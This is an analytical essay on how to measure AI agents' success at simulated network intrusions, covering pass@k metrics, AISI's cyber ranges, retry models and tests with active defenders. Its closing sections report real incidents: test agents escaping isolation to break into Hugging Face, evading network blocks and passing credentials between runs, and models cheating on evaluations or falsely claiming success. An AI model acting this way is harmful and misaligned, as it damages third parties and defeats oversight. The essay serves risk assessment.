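### Four in a row or four times as long

Zhao cites an October 2026 preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, *The reliability gap*, which uses METR's runs to calculate the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time (a pass^4 of 50%). Averaged across the models, that length was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% time horizon in the older release and 2.39 times shorter in the newer one. With a constant hazard, it would have been four times shorter.

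Take an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours. By the first ratio, it has an even chance of four straight successes at a 52-minute task. Four times 52 minutes is about three and a half hours, well past the agent's two-hour horizon, so its chance of completing one task of that length must be under 50%. To see how far under, suppose its success rate follows a simple version of METR's curve, 1/(1 + t/h):

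| What the agent has to do | Chance |
|---|---|
| One 52-minute task, once | 70% |
| The same 52-minute task in four fresh runs | 50% |
| One task of about three and a half hours | 37% |
| Four unrelated 52-minute tasks, once each | 24% |

Pass^4 overstates success on the long task by about a third and success on the four unrelated tasks by a factor of two. The cause of the first gap is unknown, but the second follows from the inequality. An agent that has already solved a task is likely to solve it again, but the next task may be one it can never solve.

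An intrusion's position between the last two rows depends on how similar its stages are for the agent. Reconnaissance and privilege escalation require different knowledge, which suggests the bottom row, but the chance of success is higher if good reconnaissance makes the later stages easier. METR's data can't show which row is closer, because a long software task usually stays within one project and may test the same few skills throughout.

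### How much carries over to cyber tasks

The inequality is arithmetic, so it also holds for hacking. The findings about hazards apply only to the extent that hacking resembles software work, and they come from models older than GPT-6 Astra.

Time horizons for cyber tasks do exist, but they are few and hard to compare:

| Measured by | Models | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Best models of mid-2025 | 50% | 6 minutes |
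| Lyptus Research | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | About 3 hours |
| AISI | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 16 minutes |

Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, combined five hacking benchmarks and gave each model a single run per task, so there are no pairs of runs to compare. The figure for Lyptus, an AI safety research firm that tested ten security professionals alongside the models, comes from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The third is from the UK's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

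Converting an 80% horizon into a 50% horizon requires an assumption about the hazard. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a constant hazard, its 80% horizon of 16 minutes would imply a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. With Ord's later shape parameter of 0.6, the 50% horizon would be about 1 hour 46 minutes.

The 16-minute figure is also ambiguous, as any average score is, because a model can reach 80% by solving four out of five tasks every time or by solving every task four times out of five. METR's 83% agreement suggests that the models it tested are closer to the first case, where another run seldom helps. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which allowing for such differences between tasks changed METR's 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten.

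For the newest models, time horizons on these tests are close to uninformative. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months, but Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend by a wide margin. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, even though AISI had capped the computing available for each run. A curve fitted to success rates this high cannot show the task length at which the models would begin to fail.

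Human estimates of difficulty can also be a poor guide to success. On FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware, Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium and 17% of the hard. GPT-6 Astra's rates were 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any at the highest level, "Elite". An evaluator who used results on the easy and medium challenges to predict results on the hard ones would have been wrong about both models.

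Repeated runs of single tasks also can't reveal a composition gap like the one in Irregular's scenarios. Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex was weak at planning over long stretches, adapting to a scenario and reasoning about how to avoid detection, skills that well-defined single problems hardly test.

Evaluators could check some of this with runs they already have. AISI gives models five attempts at each of 70 cyber tasks and publishes the average success rate. Five attempts are enough to calculate pass^2, and AISI has human times for its cyber tasks, so it could look for length factors as Zhao did.

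A simulated network would allow a better test of whether an agent's hazard, its risk of failing at the next step, rises or falls during a task. This test requires the same task at several lengths, but each of METR's tasks has only one. An attack on a network has natural stopping points, so a single run shows whether the agent completed the first five steps, the first ten or all of them.

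## How often AI agents complete a whole simulated intrusion

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges in which an agent has to carry an attack through to its final goal, and records how many runs succeed. In April 2026, the best model reached the goal in three runs out of ten on a small, weakly defended network. By December, two newer models had reached it in every completed run on a much better protected network. These counts are the most direct public evidence on end-to-end success, although each range leaves out part of a real intrusion.

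### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company. The network has around 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder, and the agent starts without any passwords and has to reach a protected database. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours. The agent starts with a connection to the company's network, so the simulation does not test whether it could get in from outside.

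| Model | Runs finished | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not given |

News outlets, including The Decoder, reported that GPT-5.5 completed the intrusion in 2 of 10 attempts. In May 2026, AISI put the figure at 3 of 10 without explaining the difference. With only ten attempts, counting two successes instead of three lowers the unbiased estimate of pass@3 from 71% to 53%.

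A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The April version of Mythos Preview never completed it, but AISI noted that the model got stuck in the office part of the network. Its score of zero is therefore almost no evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

### Where the failed runs stopped

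The step counts for Mythos Preview allow a rough check on whether its failures were spread evenly. Suppose that the 32 steps come in a fixed order, that all are equally hard, and that a run ends at the first failure. To finish 30% of its runs, the agent would need a success rate per step of

0.3^(1/32) ≈ 96.3%

The average number of steps completed would then be the sum of the chances of getting past step 1, step 2 and so on:

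0.963 + 0.963² + … + 0.963³² ≈ 18

AISI observed an average of 22 completed steps per run across ten runs. The three finished runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18. If all the steps had been equally hard, the failed runs would have averaged only about 12.

The failures seem to have come late. A chain with one hard step would fit both numbers. In an invented example, if 31 of the steps succeeded 99% of the time and step 21 succeeded only 41% of the time, an agent would finish 30% of its runs and complete about 22 steps on average. The pattern of failures matters because raising step 21's success rate to 99% would increase the completion rate from 30% to 72%. In the chain of equal steps, raising any one step to 99% would increase it only to 31%.

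Seven failed runs are too few to establish whether one hard step caused the late failures. If all the steps were equally hard, seven failed runs would still get this far on average about 6% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the steps are roughly sequential. Late failures could instead come from a hazard rate that rises during a run.

Going the other way, from average steps to completion rates, gives figures that are too high for both models:

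| Model | Average steps | Completion rate if all steps were equally hard | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |

Neither gap is large for a sample of ten runs. Opus 4.6 never finished a run, though a reader who knew only that it got halfway on average might have expected it to finish about one in five.

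### How much a run is allowed to spend

An agent that keeps failing on a cyber range could run indefinitely, so evaluators limit the number of tokens it can use. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as it approached that limit, and AISI expects it would have done better with a higher one. According to The Decoder, AISI's charts show older models such as GPT-4o levelling off early, while the newest ones climb steeply beyond a million tokens.

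The same charts show several of the metrics at once. At each token count, a line marks the average run and a shaded band stretches from the worst run to the best. For a model with ten runs, the top of the band is best-of-10, and the bottom is the nearest equivalent to pass^10 for partial credit, since every run got at least that far. Comparing the bands of different models is risky because the number of runs varies, and more runs tend to produce a wider band. For some older models, AISI made 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million.

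AISI uses a much lower limit of 2.5 million tokens on its shorter cyber tasks so that it can compare models over time. Without that limit, GPT-5.5 solved even the one long task it had sometimes failed, and success rates are so high that AISI can no longer calculate a time horizon. In a later summary, AISI adds that raising the limits also changes how fast the best models appear to be improving.

If a task needs more tokens than the limit for each run allows, every run fails and pass@k is zero however large k is. Ten short runs therefore can't always replace one long run with the same total number of tokens, and a published pass@k means little without the token limit for each run.

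### Zero Energy

After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI built harder ranges. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted weaknesses in earlier ranges for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route. Nobody therefore knew beforehand whether an attack could succeed.

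Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes the set-up in AISI's technical report. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The network has three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for signs of attack. The agents started on their own machine, with a network connection but no accounts. AISI told them only their goal, administrative control of the research part, which they had to prove by recovering a scrambled copy of its administrator's password.

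The NCSC's review found no complete route to that goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
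| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

On this range, the two Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen agents do this on its earlier ranges.

Many news reports gave a different time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* takes its headline from the fastest of the twelve runs, which lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* also reports just over five hours, without mentioning that other runs took longer. A typical run took almost three times as long as the fastest and cost more than three times as much.

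GPT-6 Astra's score excludes a twelfth run, which was cut short by an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Excluding it is reasonable, since the model did not cause the problem. But counting it as a failure would lower pass@1 from 100% to 92% and the estimate of pass^8 from 100% to 33%, because only a third of the possible groups of eight runs would not include it.

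The token limit could have had an even larger effect. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at that point, about six of the twelve would have succeeded, assuming the lower limit didn't change how the model worked. Pass@1 would have been 50%, and the pass^8 estimate would have dropped from 100% to zero, while the pass@8 estimate would have stayed at 100%. At the 2.5 million tokens that AISI allows for short tasks, probably no run would have succeeded, since even the fastest one cost nearly a third as much as the median.

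### What Zero Energy left out

A misconfigured router, which AISI's checks had not caught, gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. They could reach protected internal servers from their own machine without first taking over the machines that face the outside world, though they still had no passwords. AISI calls this position "assumed compromise".

The Zero Energy success rates are therefore conditional on the models already having a connection to the inside. They don't measure how often the models would get one. If an agent got that connection in half its attempts, a 100% success rate from the inside would become 50% for the whole operation. Pass^8 would fall to 0.4%, while pass@8 would still be 99.6%.

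AISI plans to fix the error, strengthen the separation between parts of the network and test two starting positions, one outside and one inside. Comparing the results would give an estimate of how often models complete the missing stage. For instance, if a model finished 12 of 12 runs from the inside and 6 of 12 from the outside, it would be getting inside about half the time.

The goal also left out the end of an intrusion. An agent could succeed by recovering one administrator's password in scrambled form. It did not have to steal any research or keep its access, which is persistence, the last of the four common stages.

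Other conditions also made the test easier than many real attacks would be:

- AISI had disabled the safeguards that make public versions of the models refuse to help with attacks.
- The protective software was automatic. No person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to the intrusion.
- A set of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard, which shields stored passwords, was off because it did not work well on the simulated machines.
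- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small and had no real users.

It is less clear whether some other differences made Zero Energy easier or harder to attack than a real network. Zero Energy ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services for at least part of their security. It also had none of the old, half-forgotten systems that accumulate in real networks and might make them easier to enter than a newly built one.

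The lack of internet access and human help held the models back, and AISI thinks that better supporting software or a larger budget could improve the results. It calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is fair for a network where nobody responds, but the success rate against a real company could be lower than 12 out of 12, because the models might fail to get in or a security team might notice them.

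Some recorded successes may also be false. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. On Zero Energy, a model proved success by obtaining a specific secret, which is difficult to do without breaking in. But as the router error shows, the model may break in by a path that the designers never meant to test.

### What ten or twelve runs can show

An exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result from a small sample. If the true rate were at the lower end of the interval, a result at least as good as the one observed would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the same holds at the upper end for a result at least as poor.

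For twelve successes in twelve runs, the lower end is easy to find. An agent with success rate p succeeds in all twelve with probability p^12, so

p^12 = 0.025, and p ≈ 0.74

An agent that fails about one run in four could therefore, with some luck, match GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record, but that agent's pass^8 would be about 9%, not 100%.

The table applies the same method to three results from AISI's ranges. Each cell gives the lowest and highest values compatible with the result.

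| Result | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 (Opus 4.6, The Last Ones) | 0–31% | 0–95% | 0–0.008% |
| 3 of 10 (Mythos Preview, The Last Ones) | 7–65% | 42–99.98% | 0–3% |
| 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy) | 74–100% | 99.998–100% | 9–100% |

When an agent fails every test run, its pass^8 is practically zero, but its pass@8 could be almost anything. If it succeeds in every run, its pass@8 is practically certain and the uncertainty is in its pass^8. AISI's twelve runs are ample evidence that an attacker with eight tries at this network would get in at least once, but weak evidence that all eight tries would work.

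Showing high reliability takes many more runs. An agent would have to succeed 43 times in a row for the interval to rule out a pass^8 below 50%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 43 runs would come to about $7,200. A government institute could afford that, but the total would rise quickly with more models and networks.

Differences between models can also be due to chance. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs, and the April version in three of ten. If the two versions were equally good and shared nine successes in twenty runs, a gap of at least three would still arise 37% of the time. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which the April version could not, and this makes a real improvement more likely than the results on The Last Ones alone would.

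The gap on Zero Energy is much larger. Suppose AISI had given GPT-5.6 Sol only three runs and all had failed, compared with GPT-6.2 Astra's success in all twelve of its runs. If the models were equally capable, the chance that all three failures in the fifteen runs would be GPT-5.6 Sol's is 1 in 455. Fifteen runs are too few to determine either model's exact success rate, but they leave no serious doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra is better on this network.

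### One network or forty

Twelve runs on Zero Energy still sample only one network, and the exact 95% confidence interval for one success in one try is 2.5% to 100%.

Evaluators can instead use the same effort to test many networks. Brian Singer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University did this with Incalmo, a system in which a language model plans an attack in broad terms and specialised programs carry out the details. Incalmo captured important machines or data on 37 of 40 simulated networks, each with 22 to 50 machines. Existing systems based on language models did so on 3. Singer and colleagues rightly treat reliability over repeated runs as a separate question, since an agent could succeed on a network once and fail on the next attempt.

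The exact 95% confidence interval for 37 of 40 is 80% to 98%. It applies to networks like those the researchers designed for the test, not to company networks in general. Even so, it estimates the share of such networks the system can get through, and AISI's two or three ranges are too few to do this. The gap between 3 and 37 also supports AISI's warning that better supporting software could improve AISI's results.

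For an attacker with a list of possible victims, the share of vulnerable networks may matter more than the success rate on any one of them. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the Zero Energy test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or avoid a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without human help. This is a judgement about the security practices the NCSC commonly sees, and no experiment has yet measured that share. Haigh also expects models with openly available weights to reach similar ability during 2027.

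### From no success to every run

On Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, the choice among pass@1, pass@k and pass^k makes no difference to the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026, scores zero on all three, and both Astra models score an estimated 100%. The metrics can differ only for an agent that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and no model scored between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI described in September.

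None of these scores could have given warning, because a zero doesn't show how close the agent came. The results on The Last Ones give more support for counting progress within a run. Before any model had finished that range, Opus 4.6 was completing half the steps on average. This average greatly overstated its chance of finishing, but it did show that a model might soon finish. Counting steps is harder on a range like Zero Energy, which has no planted route and so no agreed list of steps.

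Tests of single skills only weakly predicted whether a model would complete a whole intrusion. Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on separate network-attack tasks and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. If an operation consisted of 32 independent steps, a model with a 94% chance of success at each would still finish about 14% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's complete failure on Zero Energy therefore suggests that the range required something the model could hardly do at all, rather than that occasional errors added up over many steps. A model can average 94% across tasks and still never solve a few of them.

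GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored about the same on Irregular's tests of avoiding detection, at 51% and 52%. This weakness had little chance to affect the results on Zero Energy, which had no security team to respond. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, so AISI's description of Zero Energy as a secure network does not mean it was as secure as a network can be.

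Models that succeed on every attempt can still differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra tie on every pass metric, but the newer model typically takes about a third of the time (15 hours instead of 43) and costs about 40% as much. The time saved could determine whether an attacker finishes before anyone notices.

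## Can an attacker retry a failed stage?

Nobody responded to alerts on Zero Energy, so an agent whose first idea failed could try another. On a network with a watchful security team, the same failure might have ended the operation. People who favour pass^k tend to assume that a failed stage ends the operation, while people who favour best-of-k tend to assume that it has no consequences, and both assumptions are extreme cases of one formula.

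### The chance of getting through with retries

Suppose that each try at a stage succeeds with probability p. After a failed try, the operation ends with probability d, because defenders notice the intruder and shut them out or the intruder loses access in some other way. Otherwise the intruder keeps all earlier progress and tries again, with no limit on the number of tries. Let S be the probability that the intruder eventually completes the stage.

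The first try succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d) it fails without ending the operation, which leaves the intruder in the same position as before, with the same chance S. So

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

and solving for S gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If d = 1, every failure is final and S equals p. If d = 0, the intruder can always retry after a failure and eventually gets through for any p above zero.

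Retries multiply the intruder's odds of passing a stage by 1/d, where d is the probability that a failed try ends the operation. In the four-stage example, exploitation has even odds on a single try. If one failure in five ends the operation, retries raise the odds to 5 to 1, a success probability of 83%.

| d | Reconnaissance | Exploitation | Privilege escalation | Persistence | Whole operation |
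|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 21.6% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 67% | 75% | 89% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 83% | 88% | 95% | 69% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An agent with the same skill at every stage can finish anywhere from a fifth of its operations to all of them, depending on how many retries the network allows. With unlimited retries, it would fail about twice on average before completing the fourth stage, so it needs to survive only about two mistakes.

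The value of reliability to an attacker therefore depends on d. Raising the success rate of exploitation from 50% to 80% would increase the agent's chance of finishing from 22% to 35% if every failure is final, but only from 69% to 78% if one failure in five is final. In the second case, halving d instead would help more, raising the chance from 69% to 82%.

Low values of d help an attacker most at the hardest stages. If each try at a stage has a 5% chance of success, the attacker gets through 5% of the time when every failure is final and 72% of the time when only one failure in fifty is final.

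### Three tries or three restarts

An intruder may have time or money for only k tries at a stage. The chance of getting through is then

p(1 − r^k) / (1 − r), where r = (1 − p)(1 − d)

and r is the chance that a try fails without ending the operation. With d = 0 this is exactly the stage's pass@k. Multiplying pass@k scores across stages, which badly overstates an agent that gets one try at each, is thus correct for a network that never reacts to failure.

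With three tries at each stage and no detection, the example agent finishes the operation 81% of the time. With three attempts at the whole operation, each from the beginning, it finishes 52% of the time, because an agent that fails at persistence has to repeat the three earlier stages. It would need seven full attempts to match the success rate of three tries per stage. A pass@k score for whole operations can understate how likely an attacker is to succeed if they can resume after a failure.

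### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that tries are independent, that p stays the same from one try to the next, and that defenders react only to failures. None of these assumptions is quite true of a real intrusion.

Successful actions can attract attention too. *StealthBench* (Dawson, 2026) collects 11 incidents from real security testing in which AI agents found genuine flaws but exposed themselves in ways a careful professional would avoid. It uses them to build 14 test scenarios, in which a panel of three language models judges how well an agent stays hidden. One score is the share of runs in which the agent solves the task but gives itself away. A panel's verdict is weaker evidence than an alert from a working security team, but the original incidents show that an agent can succeed and still expose itself.

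The formula can allow for this. If completing a stage also ends the operation 10% of the time, the chance of finishing is multiplied by 0.9^4, or about 0.66. With d = 0.2, that chance falls from 69% to 45%, and even with d = 0 it is only 66%.

Retries are not independent when a stage is hard for a lasting reason, such as a defence the agent can never get past. Retrying then does not help, however low d is.

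The success rate can also change during an operation. It falls if an agent keeps trying an idea that has already failed, and it rises if the agent learns from the failure. Both effects appeared in an experiment with a small model.

### Environments that can be reset

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) classifies environments by whether an attacker can return the target to its starting condition. A "stateful" environment keeps the effects of the attacker's actions, like a login page that locks an account after several failures. In a "non-stateful" one, the attacker can restore the original conditions or has identical copies, for example when studying a program on their own computer. The paper uses pass@1 for stateful environments, where the attacker gets a single run, and pass@k for non-stateful ones, where the attacker gets as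 many runs as the budget allows.

This amounts to choosing either d = 1 or d = 0 for a whole run. Their own login page example falls between the two, because the first few failures have no consequences and a later one locks the account.

Wei and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model from 2024, on 36 puzzles from a hacking competition for high school students. It solved 58% of them in single runs. They then allowed a hypothetical attacker eight GPU-hours, costing less than $36, to improve the success rate. When the attacker could reset the puzzles, the rate rose to above 81%.

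Having the model review its last failed run, rewrite its own instructions and start again was a better use of the money than plain repetition. An ordinary pass@k, calculated from identical runs, would not capture this improvement and would therefore underestimate an attacker who learns from failure.

In a stateful environment, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand. Wei and colleagues trained the model on 33 of its own successful runs at practice puzzles, and it then did better on new ones. Doubling the length of the training raised its pass@1 on the practice puzzles but made its attempts more alike, so its pass@k fell at larger k. This training also takes a lot of computing. Wei and colleagues conclude that, with a small budget, the main danger is in environments where the attacker can reset the target.

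Retries that keep earlier progress happen within a single run, and a stateful environment doesn't rule them out. When Wei and colleagues raised the limit on actions per run from 10 to 30, the model solved more puzzles, but the gains tailed off. Sometimes it repeated the same command without making progress. When an agent is stuck like that, p has dropped to about zero, so more tries won't help.

These results all come from the same set of puzzles. The researchers represented a stateful environment by counting only single runs, and no defender ever locked the agent out. The study shows how much d matters but does not measure it.

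### Tests with active defenders

In principle, an evaluator could estimate d simply by dividing the number of failed tries that ended the operation by the total number of failed tries. If an agent failed 50 times over 20 runs, and defenders shut it out after 10 of those failures, the estimate would be 0.2.

This requires a defended range. AISI did not penalise models on The Last Ones for actions that would set off alerts, but it has said that it plans ranges with active defenders.

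*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents defending networks against an AI attacker. The attacker always ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The defender ran on either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model meant to run on a company's own machines.

The first experiments were one-hour sessions on two networks. On the smaller network, which had 6 machines, the attacker captured all six targets when nobody defended, four when a defender guarded one machine, and none when defenders covered every machine. On the larger network, which had 30 machines, it captured 20 of 30 targets when nobody defended, between 18 and 21 when a defender guarded one machine, and none when defenders covered every machine. Guarding one machine achieved little because the attacker could usually retry through another machine just like it.

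On the larger network, the defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable, which makes the zeros less impressive. A real company could not block that much traffic without shutting out its own staff and customers.

The next tests used two more realistic networks, one imitating a technology company and the other a healthcare provider and a government agency. These sessions had no time limit, and the researchers recorded when the defender first noticed the attacker.

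| Network | Defender | First detection | Attacker contained | Machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | After about 2 hours | No | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | After about 20 minutes | No | 11 of 13 |
| Healthcare and government | Claude Opus 4.6 | After 32 minutes | 16 minutes later | 0 of 15 |
| Healthcare and government | alias2-mini | Never | No | 0 of 15 |

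Each row is a single run. The defender detected the attacker in three of them and contained it in one, so detection doesn't necessarily end an operation. A failure ends an operation only if someone notices it, decides to act, and acts effectively. On the company network, alias2-mini detected the attacker quickly but left its main route open, and four hours in, alias2-mini accidentally locked itself out.

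In the last row, d was effectively zero, so the attacker could fail as often as it liked for more than four and a half hours. It still took over nothing, because the network's existing security was too strong for it and retrying doesn't help when p is zero.

How to interpret the first row depends heavily on what counts as a try. The defender recorded 6,192 hostile login attempts, blocked the attacker's address, and still lost control of the network after about 12 hours. If each attempt is a try, the chance that a failure is final must have been tiny. But if they all belong to one failed approach, the run contains only a handful of tries and provides very little evidence about d.

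The comparison with undefended networks is also weak. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the Opus defender cut the number of machines lost on the company network from 11 to 6. But the attacker took 11 machines in only one of two undefended sessions. In the other, during which some machines crashed, it also took 6. On the healthcare and government network, the undefended attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over everything. In its first session, which lasted a little over four hours, it took 3 machines. The defended runs lasted five and seven hours, so that first session is a fairer comparison than the full 48 hours, and it makes the defenders' effect look smaller.

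Several conditions favoured the defenders. They started half an hour early, with administrator passwords and a full description of the network. The attacker made a lot of noise despite instructions to be stealthy, and the researchers think their results probably overstate how well defenders detect intrusions. A newer attacker, such as one of the Astra models, might do better against the same defences.

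AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test on a more realistic target, a copy of the institute's research platform with the same detection systems as the original. Over two weeks, several models looked for ways to reach data they should not have been able to read, and some succeeded. A basic commercial alerting system flagged nothing the autonomous agents did, but a more advanced one flagged some of their aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to gain access. This is some evidence that failures are more visible than successes, at least when the agent keeps trying. However, AISI gives no detection rate, and the exercise was a search for flaws rather than a contest with a security team.

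Neither test gives a value for d, so the 22%, 69% and 91% in the table are all possible figures for the same agent.

### When detection takes time

A constant d may also be the wrong way to describe defenders who need time to react. In the one successful containment, the defenders excluded the attacker 48 minutes after it started, and any failure before then carried no penalty. The relevant quantity in such a case is the number of attempts the agent can make before it is excluded.

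Suppose that each try in the four-stage example takes 15 minutes and that no failure ends the operation until the defenders shut the intruder out at a fixed time:

| Defenders act after | Chance that the agent has already finished |
|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 0% |
| 1 hour | 22% |
| 1.5 hours | 68% |
| 2 hours | 90% |

An hour allows four tries, so each stage has to work the first time. A second hour makes success likely. An agent that worked twice as fast would have a 90% chance of succeeding within the first hour, even if it were no more reliable on each try.

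On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took more than five hours, so defenders who contained it within 48 minutes would have stopped all twelve runs. It is unclear whether they would have noticed it that soon, because nobody knows if it is as noisy as Opus 4.6.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real operation in which attackers used Claude Code to do most of the work of breaking into other organisations. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that they targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the intrusions succeeded, and the attackers could evidently tolerate many failures.

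Anthropic also found that Claude often overstated its results, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check what it told them. This weakens the argument for best-of-k that an intruder can tell when an attempt has worked, because an agent working alone may not be able to tell, even though a person usually can.

A false report of success lowers the chance of finishing in the same way as a higher d. An agent that mistakes a failed stage for a completed one moves on without retrying it. If defenders never react but the agent misjudges one failure in five this way, its chance of finishing all four stages is 69%, the same as if one failure in five had led defenders to exclude it. The chance would be somewhat higher if the agent ran into a later problem and went back to correct the mistake.

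Anthropic uncovered the campaign by investigating suspicious activity it detected in mid-September 2025, and it banned the accounts involved. A model provider can therefore end an operation that the targets have not noticed, if the attackers depend on its service. It can also end many operations at once. The 91% chance of at least one success against ten companies assumed that a problem at one target would not affect the others. That assumption fails if the attacks share an account, because a ban would stop all of them.

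Anthropic did not publish a count of failed tries, so the campaign can't supply an estimate of d either.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The attackers in the second operation were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks. In July 2026, they got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them solve the tests. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the tests.

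The agents retried constantly. When OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent from the internet, it found another way through. Agents in separate runs also left one another messages on an internal system, sharing passwords and working methods, and agents in later runs built on what earlier ones had found.

Letting each run resume where the last one stopped breaks the rule that every run starts fresh, and it favours the attacker. With three runs of the four-stage example, each ending at its first failure, the chance that at least one finishes is 52% if every run starts from the beginning and 68% if each resumes where the last one stopped. A pass@3 from properly isolated runs would be the lower figure.

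OpenAI noticed parts of this well before the intrusion. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the on-call staff traced the activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage, a second alert on 5 July led the company to take the compromised system offline and revoke the agents' passwords. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again by a new route.

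Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses language models to pick out real threats from routine alerts. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which draws on the company's later reconstruction, the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July and had access for about two and a half days, until the company cut them off on 13 July. By then the agents had run code on 41 of the workers that serve its datasets, gained administrator-level access elsewhere and downloaded four private code repositories.

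OpenAI did not realise that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July, a day after a further alert and four days after Hugging Face made the break-in public.

The reconstruction covers 17,613 actions across the whole campaign, including those before the agents entered Hugging Face. If each had carried even a 0.1% chance of ending the operation, the chance of lasting that long would have been about 2 in 100 million. The earlier four-stage example used a 1% risk of detection per action, which looks far too high for an intrusion like this. But most of these actions were tiny, and many presumably succeeded, so the figure doesn't give the chance that a failed stage is final.

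One intrusion is also an unrepresentative sample. Defenders who shut an agent out after its first mistake have little to announce, and the agent's owner may never hear of it. The operations that become public are mostly those that survived their early failures, so estimates of d based on them will tend to be too low.
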